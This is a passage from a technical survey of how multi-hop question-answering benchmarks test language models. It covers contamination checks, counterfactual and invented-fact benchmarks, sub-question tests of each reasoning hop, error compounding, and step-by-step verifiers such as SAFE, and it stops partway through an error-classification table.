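The simplest way to test whether a model is answering from memory is to withhold the passages. Li, Xing and colleagues (2026) did this in *Retrieving Complementary Evidence for Multi-Hop RAG with Semantic Gain Graphs*, using two open models and 1,000 questions from each benchmark. They also ran the models with HippoRAG 2, a search system that follows links between passages. The figures are percentages of exact matches.

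| Model and what it could use | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, question only | 25.6 | 26.5 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, with search | 55.4 | 51.1 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, question only | 29.7 | 29.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with search | 56.4 | 57.1 | 29.6 |

Without being given any text, the models answered about half as many questions correctly as they did with search on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, and about a fifth as many on MuSiQue.

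Some of the score on 2WikiMultihopQA probably comes from guessing on its yes-or-no questions. Qwen2.5-72B scores only one point higher on this dataset than the 7-billion-parameter model in *A2Search*, a tenth of its size. If the models mainly recalled these answers, the gap would probably be larger. On HotpotQA the two big models score six and ten points higher than the small one, which looks more like recall. The studies used different samples and prompts, so small differences mean little.

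Closed-book scores also depend on how researchers ask the questions. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) cites an F1 above 26 for Llama-3.3-70B on MuSiQue without documents. Li, Xing and colleagues report 16.7 for the same model, although they took their questions from the project that produced the higher figure. Presumably the prompts or the scoring differed.

A good closed-book score shows that a model could have answered from memory, but not that it did so when it had the passages. A poor score does not rule out contamination either. The model may have learned both facts but fail to combine them unaided, then use them to identify the answer once a passage mentions it.

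Some benchmark makers use closed-book answering as a filter. For *RECON* (2026), a test of how well AI agents combine facts from long documents, three models tried each of 1,604 questions without the documents and were allowed to abstain. The researchers flagged any question that at least two of the models answered correctly. The evaluation set has 1,414 questions, and the paper warns that the same models' closed-book scores on it are biased downwards because they had mostly failed these questions. Such a filter can go out of date as models learn more, as MuSiQue's did.

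### Perplexity and unfinished questions

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, so a researcher can measure how well it predicts a given text. Li uses a logarithmic form of perplexity, a standard measure of this:

P(*d*) = −(1/*N*) × Σ*ᵢ* log₂ *q*(*dᵢ* | all earlier tokens)

Here *d* is a text of *N* tokens, and *q* is the probability the model gave to token *dᵢ* given the tokens before it. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, P is 1, and if it gives every token 1/8, P is 3. P is low for memorised text because models predict it well.

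Some text is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it, so Li compared each benchmark with two sets of texts of the same kind and length. For benchmarks based on Wikipedia, one set contained articles from the period of the model's training data, and the other contained articles created in June and July 2023, after the release of every model tested. Li ran GPT-3 and three sizes of Meta's LLaMA on passages from SQuAD, QuAC and BoolQ, three reading tests that use Wikipedia. All four models showed signs of having memorised the passages, and the signs were stronger in the larger models.

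This evidence covers only the passages, because Li could not find comparable unseen questions and answers. Li did not test a multi-hop benchmark, but the result probably holds for HotpotQA and its successors, since they use the same kind of text. Factors other than memorisation also affect the measure. LLaMA-30B predicted the news articles in XSum, a summarisation benchmark, better than the old BBC articles that were meant to show what memorised text looks like. Companies that sell access to closed models also often do not release the probabilities that the method needs.

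Exposure to a benchmark raises scores by varying amounts. Li reports that GPT-3's developers found overlap with the training data in 94% of SQuAD's test examples, and that the model's score was 6% lower on the examples without overlap. On the PIQA and ReCoRD benchmarks, the drop was only 1% to 2%.

Another method is to give a model the beginning of a test item and ask for the rest. If the model reproduces the wording, it has probably seen the item. *KMMMU* (2026), a set of Korean exam questions with images, applied this test to three frontier models. The models received the first 35% of each question longer than 150 tokens, and in one setting also the name and year of the exam as a hint. They usually made no attempt at a faithful continuation, and the paper reports no strong evidence of memorisation. But a refusal is weak evidence that a model hasn't memorised a text, since it may decline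 to reproduce one it has.

Methods for detecting contamination can disagree widely. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) applied two of them to the same 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. A web search found similar wording together with the correct answer for 13.8% of the questions. The second method, which hid part of each item and asked six models to restore it, flagged 72.5% on average. One version hid the longest word in the question, which a reader can often guess from context. The paper's baseline of 0.002% is the chance of picking that word at random from the whole vocabulary, so the 72.5% probably includes a good deal of ordinary prediction from context. The 13.8% depends on what a search engine indexes, which is not the same as a model's training data.

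Even a perfect detector of copied wording would miss the bare fact. To block that route, researchers have to change the facts.

### CofCA: new questions about invented facts

CofCA is the best-known attempt to do so for multi-hop questions. Wu, Yang and colleagues released a first version, *MRKE*, in February 2024 and presented the finished benchmark at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

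They started from 300 Wikipedia passages, which the first version drew at random from HotpotQA. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replaced names, noun phrases and other words, then translated each passage into Chinese and back into English to change the wording further. One original passage is about Elliott Lester, the English director of "Blitz", who made his directing debut in 2006 with "Love Is the Drug". The rewritten passage is about Marvin Kellaway, the British director of "Flashstrike", whose career began in 2007 with "Affection Is the Potion".

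Students of English checked the grammar of the rewritten passages. The researchers also searched the web, particularly Wikipedia, for a random selection of the passages to check that they had not appeared before. GPT-4 then wrote three questions about each passage, requiring two, three and four hops, along with sub-questions and their answers. This produced 900 new questions. Two of the researchers inspected 300 of these against their guidelines and agreed on 94%. The finished benchmark also includes 900 factual questions from existing Wikipedia-based collections for comparison.

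Wu and colleagues prompted models to answer from the given passage. GPT-4 matched the gold answer on 69.9% of the HotpotQA questions and 53.1% of the counterfactual two-hop questions. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, scored 72.2% and 59.4%. Wu and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks are contaminated and that their scores overstate how well models reason.

The first version gives both exact match and F1 for five models, with slightly different figures for GPT-4.

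| Model | EM, HotpotQA | EM, counterfactual two-hop | F1, HotpotQA | F1, counterfactual two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.3 | 53.2 | 82.2 | 67.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.1 | 40.4 | 70.4 | 56.9 |
| Gemini Pro | 62.4 | 35.0 | 71.5 | 65.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 53.1 | 32.3 | 64.1 | 53.2 |
| Bing Chat | 68.7 | 41.7 | 79.0 | 66.8 |

### How much of the gap is memory

The HotpotQA and counterfactual questions use different facts, but they may also differ in difficulty and clarity because crowd workers wrote the HotpotQA questions and GPT-4 wrote the counterfactual ones.

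Wu and colleagues also rewrote HotpotQA passages in two stages and measured GPT-4's exact-match score before and after each. They kept the sentence structure in the first stage and changed it in the second.

| Passages | GPT-4, exact match |
|---|---|
| Original | 71.35 |
| Names and phrases replaced | 65.62 |
| Sentences recast as well | 63.49 |

The score falls 7.9 points in total, a little under half of the 16.8-point gap between HotpotQA and CofCA's two-hop questions. The paper says this test used new two-hop questions "on both sets of passages", but does not state whether the 71.35 is for HotpotQA's own questions or new ones. If GPT-4 wrote the questions for the original passages too, the comparison excludes the difference between crowd workers' questions and GPT-4's, which would be the most likely reason for the smaller drop.

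Another comparison does not depend on that missing detail. GPT-4 scored 63.49 on these fully rewritten passages and 53.1 on CofCA's own two-hop questions. Both sets are about invented facts, so the ten-point difference cannot come from remembered answers and must come from the passages, the questions or the prompt. It accounts for more than half of the headline gap.

The remaining 7.9 points may not all be due to memory either. Rewriting the sentences lowered GPT-4's score by another 2.1 points, even though it could already no longer recall the answers. If the test had 300 questions, like CofCA's two-hop set, the standard error of each score would be nearly three points, so this drop could be due to chance.

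GPT-4 scored 53.1 on the two-hop questions with the sub-questions listed in the prompt, and 43.8 without them. HotpotQA does not supply sub-questions, so if GPT-4 answered its questions without them, the gap on equal terms would be about 26 points. The first version also reports that GPT-4's score falls from 53.2 at two hops to 41.6 at three. But the three-hop and four-hop scores are identical with and without sub-questions for all five models, which suggests that the researchers ran those questions only once. GPT-4's two-hop score without sub-questions is 43.7, so most of the apparent fall may be due to the prompt.

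Part of the gap also comes from the scoring. Exact match fell further than F1 for every model in the first version. Gemini Pro lost 27.4 points of exact match but only 6.4 of F1, so many of its answers must have shared words with the gold answer without matching it. Wu and colleagues give an example from GPT-4, which answered a question about the launch of a radio station with "4 August 2002" when the gold answer was "2002".

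The generated material can be strange. One four-hop question asks whether a person's birthday came before or after a 2060 event in "Gleeful Peak, Atlantis". A two-hop question asks two separate things, where the Blue Falls Empire is and what it imports. The rewritten article on the radio station gives 2002 as its launch year but 2008 as the year of its first launch in a particular city, while the two dates agree in the original article. Failing on such a passage doesn't show that a model usually relies on memory. Awkward prose is a less likely cause of failure, since GPT-4 scored no better after the second stage of rewriting, which produced more natural English.

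Counterfactual passages may also conflict with a model's training data. In one CofCA example, a coach called Alice Brown leads Brazil's national team. Because Brazil is a real country, a model may answer from what it learned in training about Brazilian coaches instead of from the passage. That would be a failure to follow the text, which is different from using memory to avoid reasoning on the original question.

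Finally, new names can remove general knowledge that any reader would legitimately use. The original radio article mentions Hyderabad, which a reader may know is a city, but the rewritten one has the station start "in Hindu". If a model does worse because it has lost this help, the drop still counts towards the gap between its scores on the two versions.

### The same questions in two worlds

Gu and colleagues designed *SynthWorlds* to avoid most of these problems. They took facts from Wikidata and renamed the people, places and organisations in them, keeping each entity's type and any relation between names. Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. A language model wrote articles about the renamed entities, and the researchers then put the real names back to create a second set. Each set has 6,290 articles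 with the same sentence structures. The researchers also wrote 1,200 questions of two to four hops, in two versions that differ only in the names.

Without any passages, six models averaged an F1 of about 20 on the questions with real names and close to 0 on those with invented names, so memory clearly helps when a model has nothing else to use. With ten passages that included all the gold ones, the models did at least as well on the invented names as on the real ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts can distract a model from the text.

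The advantage of real names returned when the models had to search for the passages. With one round of search, the gap between the two versions was wider than in the closed-book test, by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models alternated between searching and writing out their reasoning, the gap was narrower than in the closed-book test, by 5.2 and 10.3 points respectively. The search system found fewer of the right documents under invented names, and Gu and colleagues think this explains most of the remaining difference.

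The equal scores in the two worlds are strong evidence against the simplest explanation of CofCA's results, that models score well on supplied Wikipedia passages only because they remember the answers. Recent models do not need familiar names when the questions and sentences are the same. Older models may have needed them more, since the new names and split facts in *REALHOP* lowered their accuracy more than that of current models. However, equal scores do not show that models answer in the same way in both worlds. A model may read the passages carefully when the names are new but skip them when the names are familiar.

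In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy was, surprisingly, 47.2% lower on MMLU questions that models had memorised than on the rest. They counted a question as memorised if a model could reproduce its answer options exactly after seeing only the question, the name of the benchmark and five examples. Each of the three 7-billion-parameter models they tested had memorised between 909 and 982 of the 14,006 questions. Xu and colleagues argue that the memorised questions were not harder, since most of them are missing from MMLU-Pro, a later version that keeps the difficult ones.

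The criterion may have picked out something other than memorisation. MMLU has nearly 900 questions on moral scenarios, all with the same four options, which are combinations of "wrong" and "not wrong". A model that has seen five examples could copy those options without having memorised anything. If these questions make up most of the group classed as memorised, the result shows mainly that small models are bad at moral scenarios. It is weak evidence for or against contamination.

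### Events that no model has read about

Another way to keep a model from answering from memory is to ask about events that happened after its training. In *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo multiple-choice questions from weekly news quizzes dating from June 2022 to September 2024, without any articles. The model did better on the older questions, and its accuracy fell sharply around March 2023, several months before the training cutoff OpenAI reports. A new model with later training data would answer more of the questions from memory, so a benchmark of recent events needs constant updating, which makes scores from different years hard to compare.

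Glockner and colleagues used invented events instead. GPT-4o wrote 15 fictional timelines of ten events each, and news articles about them. To keep the plots from following real events under new names, GPT-4o proposed several incompatible continuations after each event, and a program picked one at random. The researchers compared the invented names with Wikipedia. They discarded 1,122 questions, 42.5% of the total, because GPT-4o could not answer them from the facts they were meant to require. Three people labelled a sample of 350 test cases. Their majority verdict matched the intended answer 94% of the time, though agreement between individuals was only moderate.

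An invented benchmark can end up in training data once it is public. Glockner and colleagues therefore released theirs in encrypted form. *SynthWorlds* instead relies on replacing the benchmark, since making its two worlds is fully automatic and cost $372 in language model fees.

Comparisons of scores on real and invented benchmarks must still account for other differences between the benchmarks. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026) gave models 18 documents, including two needed to answer the question, and varied the positions of those two. On two-hop MuSiQue questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 35.7% when both were among the first six documents and 27.6% when both were among the last six. This eight-point difference is about as large as GPT-4's loss in CofCA's matched test, but it comes from document position, not the model's knowledge of the facts. The effect of position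 was much weaker on *NeoQA*.

Invented events do make it easier to tell when a model has skipped a hop. If a model still answers a HotpotQA question after a needed fact is deleted, it may have remembered the fact or skipped the hop. The events in *NeoQA* are invented, so a model cannot have remembered the missing fact. Glockner and colleagues removed articles that a question depended on and gave the models the option of answering that the evidence was insufficient. The models often chose an ordinary answer anyway, which could only have come from a guess or a shortcut.

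## Checking the steps as well as the answer

When researchers delete a passage or invent its facts, they still judge only the model's final answer. They can also check the steps, either by asking the model about each hop separately or by examining the reasoning it writes out.

### Asking about each hop separately

For a two-hop question, the researcher asks the model the whole question and then each of its two sub-questions. In the earl example, the model has to name the 7th earl's paternal grandfather, then the 7th earl's father, then the 6th earl's father. Each answer is right or wrong, which gives eight possible outcomes. If all three are right, the answer to the whole question is at least consistent with the gold chain. If the model names the grandfather but gets one of the fathers wrong, its correct answer lacks the support the question was meant to require. If it names both fathers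 but not the grandfather, it has both facts and has failed to combine them.

Testing the steps as well as the answer began on HotpotQA. In *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer...*, Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) used a trained program to split bridge questions into two sub-questions each, and had people check and correct 1,000 of the results. They then tested three leading systems of the time, DFGN, DecompRC and CogQA, which answered between 53% and 63% of the whole questions correctly. Among the questions each system answered correctly, DFGN got at least one sub-question wrong in 60.4% of cases, DecompRC in 50.4% and CogQA in 49.8%.

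Tang and colleagues asked a system what year Guns N' Roses promoted a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. It correctly answered 1999, and gave the same answer when a sub-question named the film, *End of Days*. But when asked which film had Schwarzenegger in that role, it chose *True Lies*, which appears in a distractor passage. Tang and colleagues suspect that the system found the year by matching the band's name to nearby words.

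Some of these failures come from strict scoring. When Tang and colleagues also accepted answers that nearly matched, the three rates fell to between 38% and 49%. Others may occur because the systems had trained mainly on two-hop questions, and two of the three scored lower on the simpler sub-questions. The whole question also contains more clues than its first half. A reader who is unsure which Schwarzenegger film has the detective can work it out from the fact that only one of the films has a link to Guns N' Roses.

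### The eight outcomes on CofCA

Wu and colleagues ran the same test on large language models with CofCA's 300 two-hop questions about invented facts. The figures below are percentages of all the questions, scored by exact match.

| First sub-question | Second sub-question | Whole question | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | o1-preview | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 36.3 | 13.3 | 45.2 | 15.0 |
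| right | wrong | right | 2.0 | 6.7 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| wrong | right | right | 5.7 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 0.3 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 13.3 |
| right | right | wrong | 12.3 | 9.3 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 25.3 | 24.3 | 15.4 | 14.7 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 3.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 14.3 | 31.7 | 16.6 | 32.3 |

GPT-4 answered 44.3% of whole questions correctly, which is the sum of the top four rows. It got both the answer and the two steps right on 36.3% of questions, or about 82% of those it answered correctly. The equivalent share is about 43% for GPT-3.5 (13.3 out of 31.0), 84% for o1-preview and 39% for Gemini Pro.

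The paper's introduction cites GPT-4's low rate of correct reasoning chains, 36.3%, as evidence that scores are inflated. But that percentage is a share of all the questions, including the 55.6% that GPT-4 got wrong, and wrong answers cannot inflate a score. Only the 8.0 points of correct answers with a missed step can inflate it. The evidence for inflation is much stronger for GPT-3.5, since 17.7 of its 31.0 points lack full support.

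Even those 17.7 points may include steps that the model answered correctly but worded differently from the gold answer. On CofCA's three-hop questions, Gemini Pro and Bing Chat exactly matched the gold answer on only 3% to 7% of the sub-questions at each step, but on 29.6% and 39.6% of the whole questions, respectively. Their F1 scores on the sub-questions were between 31 and 34, so many of the answers that weren't exact matches must have shared words with the gold answer.

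The paper also reports two different scores for GPT-4 on the two-hop questions, 53.1% in its main results and 44.3% in the outcome table. The lower score is closest to the 43.8% that GPT-4 got without the sub-questions in its prompt, so the outcome test probably used that kind of prompt. If 53.1% were the right total, the share of correct answers with both steps right would be 68%, not 82%. The column for text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model that the table above omits, adds up to 110%, so it must contain at least one error.

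GPT-4 got both steps right but the whole question wrong on 12.3% of the questions. That is a quarter of the questions whose steps it knew, compared with 41% for GPT-3.5. The compositionality gap measures these failures to combine known facts. GPT-4's most common type of error was to get the first step right but both the second step and the whole question wrong, which happened on 25.3% of all questions.

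Wu and colleagues also examined 20 of GPT-4's wrong answers to four-hop questions. Nine went wrong at the first sub-question, five at the second, and four at the third or fourth. Wu and colleagues do not account for the other two. They estimate that about half of the failures begin at the first step, but with only 20 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to two thirds. Of the 20 correct answers they examined, about four followed from wrong sub-answers, which is close to the 18% in the two-hop table.

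### How errors compound

Trivedi and colleagues' formula for working through a chain also shows how errors compound. If a model gets each of *n* steps right with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability *p*^*n*, provided that the steps are independent and the final answer is right only if every step is. Long chains therefore fail often even when each step is reliable. With *p* = 0.9, a model completes an eight-step chain only 43% of the time. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the same law in terms of the error rate per step, ε, as (1 − ε)^*n*, with an upper bound of e^(−ε*n*).

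Independence is not essential. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound...*, use a more general form:

P(chain succeeds) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Here *p*ₖ is the probability that step *k* is right given that all the earlier steps were right. The equation holds however the steps depend on one another, so long as success means getting every step right.

Compounding also helps to explain why so many of the failures in CofCA began early, since a chain can first break at the fourth step only if the first three were correct. GPT-4 answered 42.3% of the four-hop questions correctly, which corresponds to about 81% per step if all steps are equally hard. About a third of the broken chains, or about seven in 20, would then break at the first step. With so few cases, the nine observed could easily be due to chance, so they are weak evidence that GPT-4 finds the first step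 especially hard.

A model's accuracy can match the product of its step accuracies even when it does not follow the chain. On CofCA's two-hop questions, GPT-4 got the first step right 75.9% of the time and the second 58.0%. The product is 44.0%, almost exactly its 44.3% accuracy on the whole questions. But it got both steps right on 48.6% of the questions, 4.6 points more than the product. It lost 12.3 points by failing to join the steps and gained 8.0 on questions where it had missed a step, and this net loss of 4.3 points nearly cancelled the 4.6-point difference.

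Models also sometimes recover from a mistake. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) worked with models that search for passages as they reason. When they labelled their data, they kept the steps that came after an error in a chain, because such a model can correct itself with a better search.

Later errors may also do more damage. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) planted mistakes in written solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A wrong arithmetic operator lowered accuracy by 70% at the earliest position tested and by 81% at the last. The paper attributes this to models often correcting themselves after early mistakes. Position made little difference for wrong numbers, which lowered accuracy by 60% at the second step and 62% at the fourth. It is less clear whether later errors do more damage in questions about people and places.

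### Omanic: four steps with known answers

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, March 2026) provides a more direct measurement. It contains 967 four-hop questions, each with its sub-questions and intermediate answers. The questions extend two-hop questions from MuSiQue with facts from Wikidata, and each includes at least one step of counting, arithmetic or comparison. Ten students spent about 300 hours checking and correcting the material. The models are given no passages, so they need to know the facts already.

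One question asks which political party in the country of the author of *Candida* was founded a certain number of years before 1968. That number is how many different three-person committees can be chosen from seven people. The answers to the four steps are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael.

Gu and colleagues offered four options for every question and sub-question, and supplied the correct earlier answers when they asked about a later step. The table gives accuracy in percent. The "Product" column multiplies the four step scores, which gives the accuracy the chain formula predicts.

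| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, answer only | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 41.7 | 49.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer only | 90.6 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 68.5 | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, answer only | 89.4 | 87.4 | 86.0 | 66.2 | 44.5 | 44.9 |
| GPT-5.4, chain of thought | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 66.2 | 70.8 |
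| Claude Sonnet 4.6, chain of thought | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 | 67.1 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, chain of thought | 94.4 | 96.3 | 91.7 | 78.4 | 65.4 | 72.6 |

Every model did better on the whole questions than the product predicts, but a model that loses the chain can still guess one of four options. If models guessed at random whenever they lost the chain, their chain-of-thought scores would be about 74% or 75%, slightly above the measured 71% to 73%. This estimate is rough because the step scores also include lucky guesses. When the models answer without writing out the steps, the same calculation gives scores 5 to 14 points too high, so they evidently failed to use some facts that they could supply separately.

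The fourth step has the lowest score in every row. Gu and colleagues see this as a bottleneck in combining several facts. But the models already had the correct earlier answers, so earlier mistakes can't have caused the errors at this step. The last sub-question is probably just harder. In the *Candida* example, it requires the founding dates of several parties and a subtraction, while the first requires only the author of a famous play.

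Gu and colleagues also ran the chain with the model's own earlier answers in place of the correct ones, to see how errors carry forward. Without a chain of thought, the average error rate at step four, the last step, was 33.0%, 4.7 points higher than with the correct answers. Most mistakes at that step would therefore have happened even if the earlier answers had been correct.

The multiple-choice format may hide some of the effects of errors in earlier steps. The options in the *Candida* question are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and Sinn Féin, all Irish parties. A model that has read them doesn't need to identify Shaw as the playwright or Ireland as his country, so a mistake about either doesn't affect its answer. The annotators checked that the question's wording did not give away the answer, but the options let a model skip two of the four hops.

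A model can also get a question wrong when it knows every step. On questions whose four steps a model answered correctly, it got the whole question right only about 60% of the time if it answered without writing out its reasoning. Chain of thought raised accuracy by 21.9 points on these questions, but made almost no difference (−0.7 points) when three of the four steps were wrong. Writing out the reasoning helps a model use the facts it knows, but does not supply facts it lacks.

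Longer reasoning did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the longest responses of any model, 6,453 tokens on average, and its accuracy at step four fell from 45.5% to 26.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's exact-match score on questions without answer options fell from 20.7% to 14.8% with a chain of thought. Gu and colleagues inspected the responses and found that Claude often put the answer inside long prose, where the scoring program could not extract it.

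### Reading the steps a model writes

A sub-question test shows whether a model can take each step, but it does not check the steps the model writes when it answers the whole question. Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) compared these written steps with a knowledge graph, a database of triples such as Wikidata. They tested five families of language models on two multi-hop datasets. The models had enough knowledge to reason about the questions, but their written reasoning was much less accurate than their answers, and they often reached a correct answer through incorrect steps.

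Ai Ishii and others also studied correct answers in 2024, using the evidence that comes with multi-hop datasets. They called a correct answer "spurious" if the model had not reached it by a fully supported path. According to *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026), they found that a non-trivial portion of correct answers on standard benchmarks were spurious. An answer can be spurious even if the model states nothing false. For example, a model may name the 5th earl after one true sentence about the 6th, without saying how the 6th earl is related to the 7th.

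### Checking each step as the model writes it

Kwon and colleagues released SAFE in April 2026 to catch such gaps before the model builds on them. One model, the generator, writes a single step. A second model, the verifier, receives the question, the passages, the steps so far and the new step, and returns a verdict, a diagnosis of any error, and guidance on what to do next. If the verdict is "invalid", the generator tries again, up to three times.

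A valid step must correspond to one triple that the passages support. The verifier first rejects steps that repeat earlier ones or stray from the reasoning path, then unsupported facts, faulty inferences and wrong final answers. Structural faults, such as repeating or straying, made up 64.1% of the errors it detected, so most of the errors were not false facts.

One question asks which of two films, *Un'estate ai Caraibi* or *Her Honor, the Governor*, had the director who died earlier. The generator began with Chester Withey's death date, which it found in one passage, but had not established that Withey directed either film. When it checked its own work, it accepted this step and went on to answer "Chester Withey" instead of naming a film. SAFE's verifier rejected the same step and prompted the generator to find the director of *Her Honor, the Governor* first. The generator then answered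 *Her Honor, the Governor*.

Kwon and colleagues made the verifier by training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 11,515 examples. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, helped write the examples, partly by inserting errors into sound chains of reasoning. They tested SAFE on 1,000 questions from each of the three benchmarks, with ten passages per question and five generators of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy across the generators, in percent, as judged by gpt-oss-120b.

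| Method | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 80.8 | 85.5 | 63.9 | 76.7 |
| Generator checks itself | 78.6 | 83.7 | 63.3 | 75.2 |
| SAFE | 90.8 | 90.3 | 75.6 | 85.6 |

The paper reports that SAFE scores an average of 8.8 points higher than no checking, the strongest alternative on average. Self-checking raised Llama 3.1 8B from 66.6% to 74.3% but lowered the scores of the other four generators, most of all Qwen2.5-14B, which fell from 80.7% to 75.1%. The average gain is 7.3 points when each generator's SAFE score is compared with the better of its other two scores. With a different judge, Llama-3.3-70B, SAFE's advantage over no checking was nearly 12 points, so the gain does not depend on using the same model as teacher and judge.

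Stronger generators gained less. On 300 questions each, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 85.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%. These gains are nine and ten extra correct answers, which could be partly due to chance. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.4 mini scored 80% with SAFE and 82% without it.

Some of the gain probably comes from the verifier doing part of the reasoning. Its guidance tells the generator what to look for next and sometimes supplies the fact. In one example, a generator confused Lake Eden, in Canada, with the hamlet of Eden, New York, and the guidance told it to state that the lake is in Alberta. With Gemma 3 12B as the generator, guidance without diagnosis gave 85.5% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for diagnosis without guidance. With checking, all five generators scored between 84.3% and 86.3%, although their scores without it ranged from 66.6% to 80.7%, as one would expect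 if the verifier were steering them. SAFE's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well the generator reasons unaided.

Kwon and colleagues also extended SAFE to cases with missing evidence. They removed one gold passage and trained the verifier to write a search query when it detected missing evidence. Accuracy rose from 44.9% without the search to 85.8% with it. Even 44.9% is high for questions missing a required passage, which is consistent with the deletion tests.

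Kim and colleagues use a step checker during training. The checker labels each step as sound or flawed, and the generator learns to prefer the sound ones. Their model averaged 34.5% exact match over five benchmarks, compared with 32.7% when they trained it the same way without the checker.

### How the verifier's own errors enter

The labels used to train a checker can be wrong. To prepare the data, Kwon and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b extract triples from each question's gold passages and look for a path to the gold answer. They removed questions with no such path as unverifiable. These questions made up 3.1% of the validation set in HotpotQA, 7.2% in 2WikiMultihopQA and 14.2% in MuSiQue.

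Some of the removed questions are faulty. One asks for the nationality of the director of *3000 Nights*. The passage describes her as a Palestinian filmmaker, but the gold answer is Lebanon, so a model that reasons correctly from the passage scores zero. Another asks about the film for which Lauren Bacall's husband won his only Oscar, but the passages never mention that she was married to Humphrey Bogart, so a model has to know this already.

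Other removals were mistakes. One discarded question asks where the newspaper that sponsors a peace initiative edited by Beena Sarwar is based. According to the passages, the Jang group is a sponsor and the *Daily Jang* is based in Karachi, which is enough to answer the question. Because Kwon and colleagues tested SAFE only on questions that passed this filter, its scores do not cover the full benchmarks. When they added 5,300 unverifiable questions to the verifier's training data, accuracy fell by an average of 2.6 points.

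Earlier mistakes may also mislead a verifier. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) describes how a language model that judges a whole chain at once can accept an unsound fifth step because it follows from an invalid fourth one. SAFE reduces this risk by checking each step before the generator continues, but a step that the verifier wrongly accepts becomes part of the text it uses to judge the next one.

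Kwon and colleagues found that correct feedback can still fail because generators sometimes ignore it and repeat their errors. They also report that 59% of the errors the verifier detected were in the first three steps, which they take as support for early checking. Some of that concentration is inevitable because fewer chains reach the later steps. The figure also excludes errors that the verifier missed.

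### Correct steps that the model may not have used

A model that answers a sub-question correctly can take that step when asked, but it may still skip it when answering the whole question. For example, a model could name the 7th earl's father when asked directly, but pick the 5th earl in the longer question because he is the only other peer in the passages. This would count as full support in the eight-outcome table. The test is therefore better at raising doubts about a correct answer than at confirming that the model followed the gold chain.

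Written steps come closer to the process that produces the answer, because the model can read them as it continues. But it can also read the question and the passages, so it may have settled on the 5th earl before it wrote a sentence about the 6th. That sentence would then be true and well supported, but irrelevant to how the model got its answer. SAFE's verifier would accept the sentence, because the verifier checks whether the passages support a step, not whether the answer depends on it.

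Changing a step and seeing if the answer changes is a more direct test of whether the answer depends on that step. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* reports large falls in accuracy after such changes, which shows that the models usually relied on their written steps in school maths problems. The result would be harder to interpret for a multi-hop question with passages. If a researcher replaced the 6th earl with another peer and the model still answered correctly, it might have corrected the mistake using the passage, or its answer might never have depended on the step.

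## Types of error in written reasoning

SAFE's verifier rejects a faulty step so that the model can try again. Other researchers have classified the errors in finished reasoning to learn which are common and which lead to wrong answers. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme for classifying errors on multi-hop questions and applies it to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer.

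### Comparing the model's hops with the gold chain

The scheme starts from the number of hops in the gold chain and the number the model took. Yadav and colleagues count a hop each time the model takes evidence from a document it has not yet used. Two facts from the same document therefore count as one hop, however many inferences the model draws from them.

The table gives one possible trace for each of the seven categories, using an invented question with two gold hops: "In which town was the designer of the Tarrow Bridge born?" One passage says that Mira Tolvak designed the bridge, and another says that she was born in Lenport. The distractors include passages on the Tarrow Tunnel, Tolvak's brother Jonas and the town of Lenport.

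| Category | Model's hops | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Right number of hops, all correct | 2 | Mira Tolvak designed the bridge. She was born in Lenport. Answer: Lenport. |
| Right number of hops, some incorrect | 2 | Mira Tolvak designed the bridge. Jonas Tolvak was born in Oskeby. Answer: Oskeby. |
| Too few hops, all correct | 1 | Mira Tolvak designed the bridge. Answer: Mira Tolvak. |
| Too few hops, some incorrect | 1 | Peter Arne designed the bridge. Answer: Peter Arne. |
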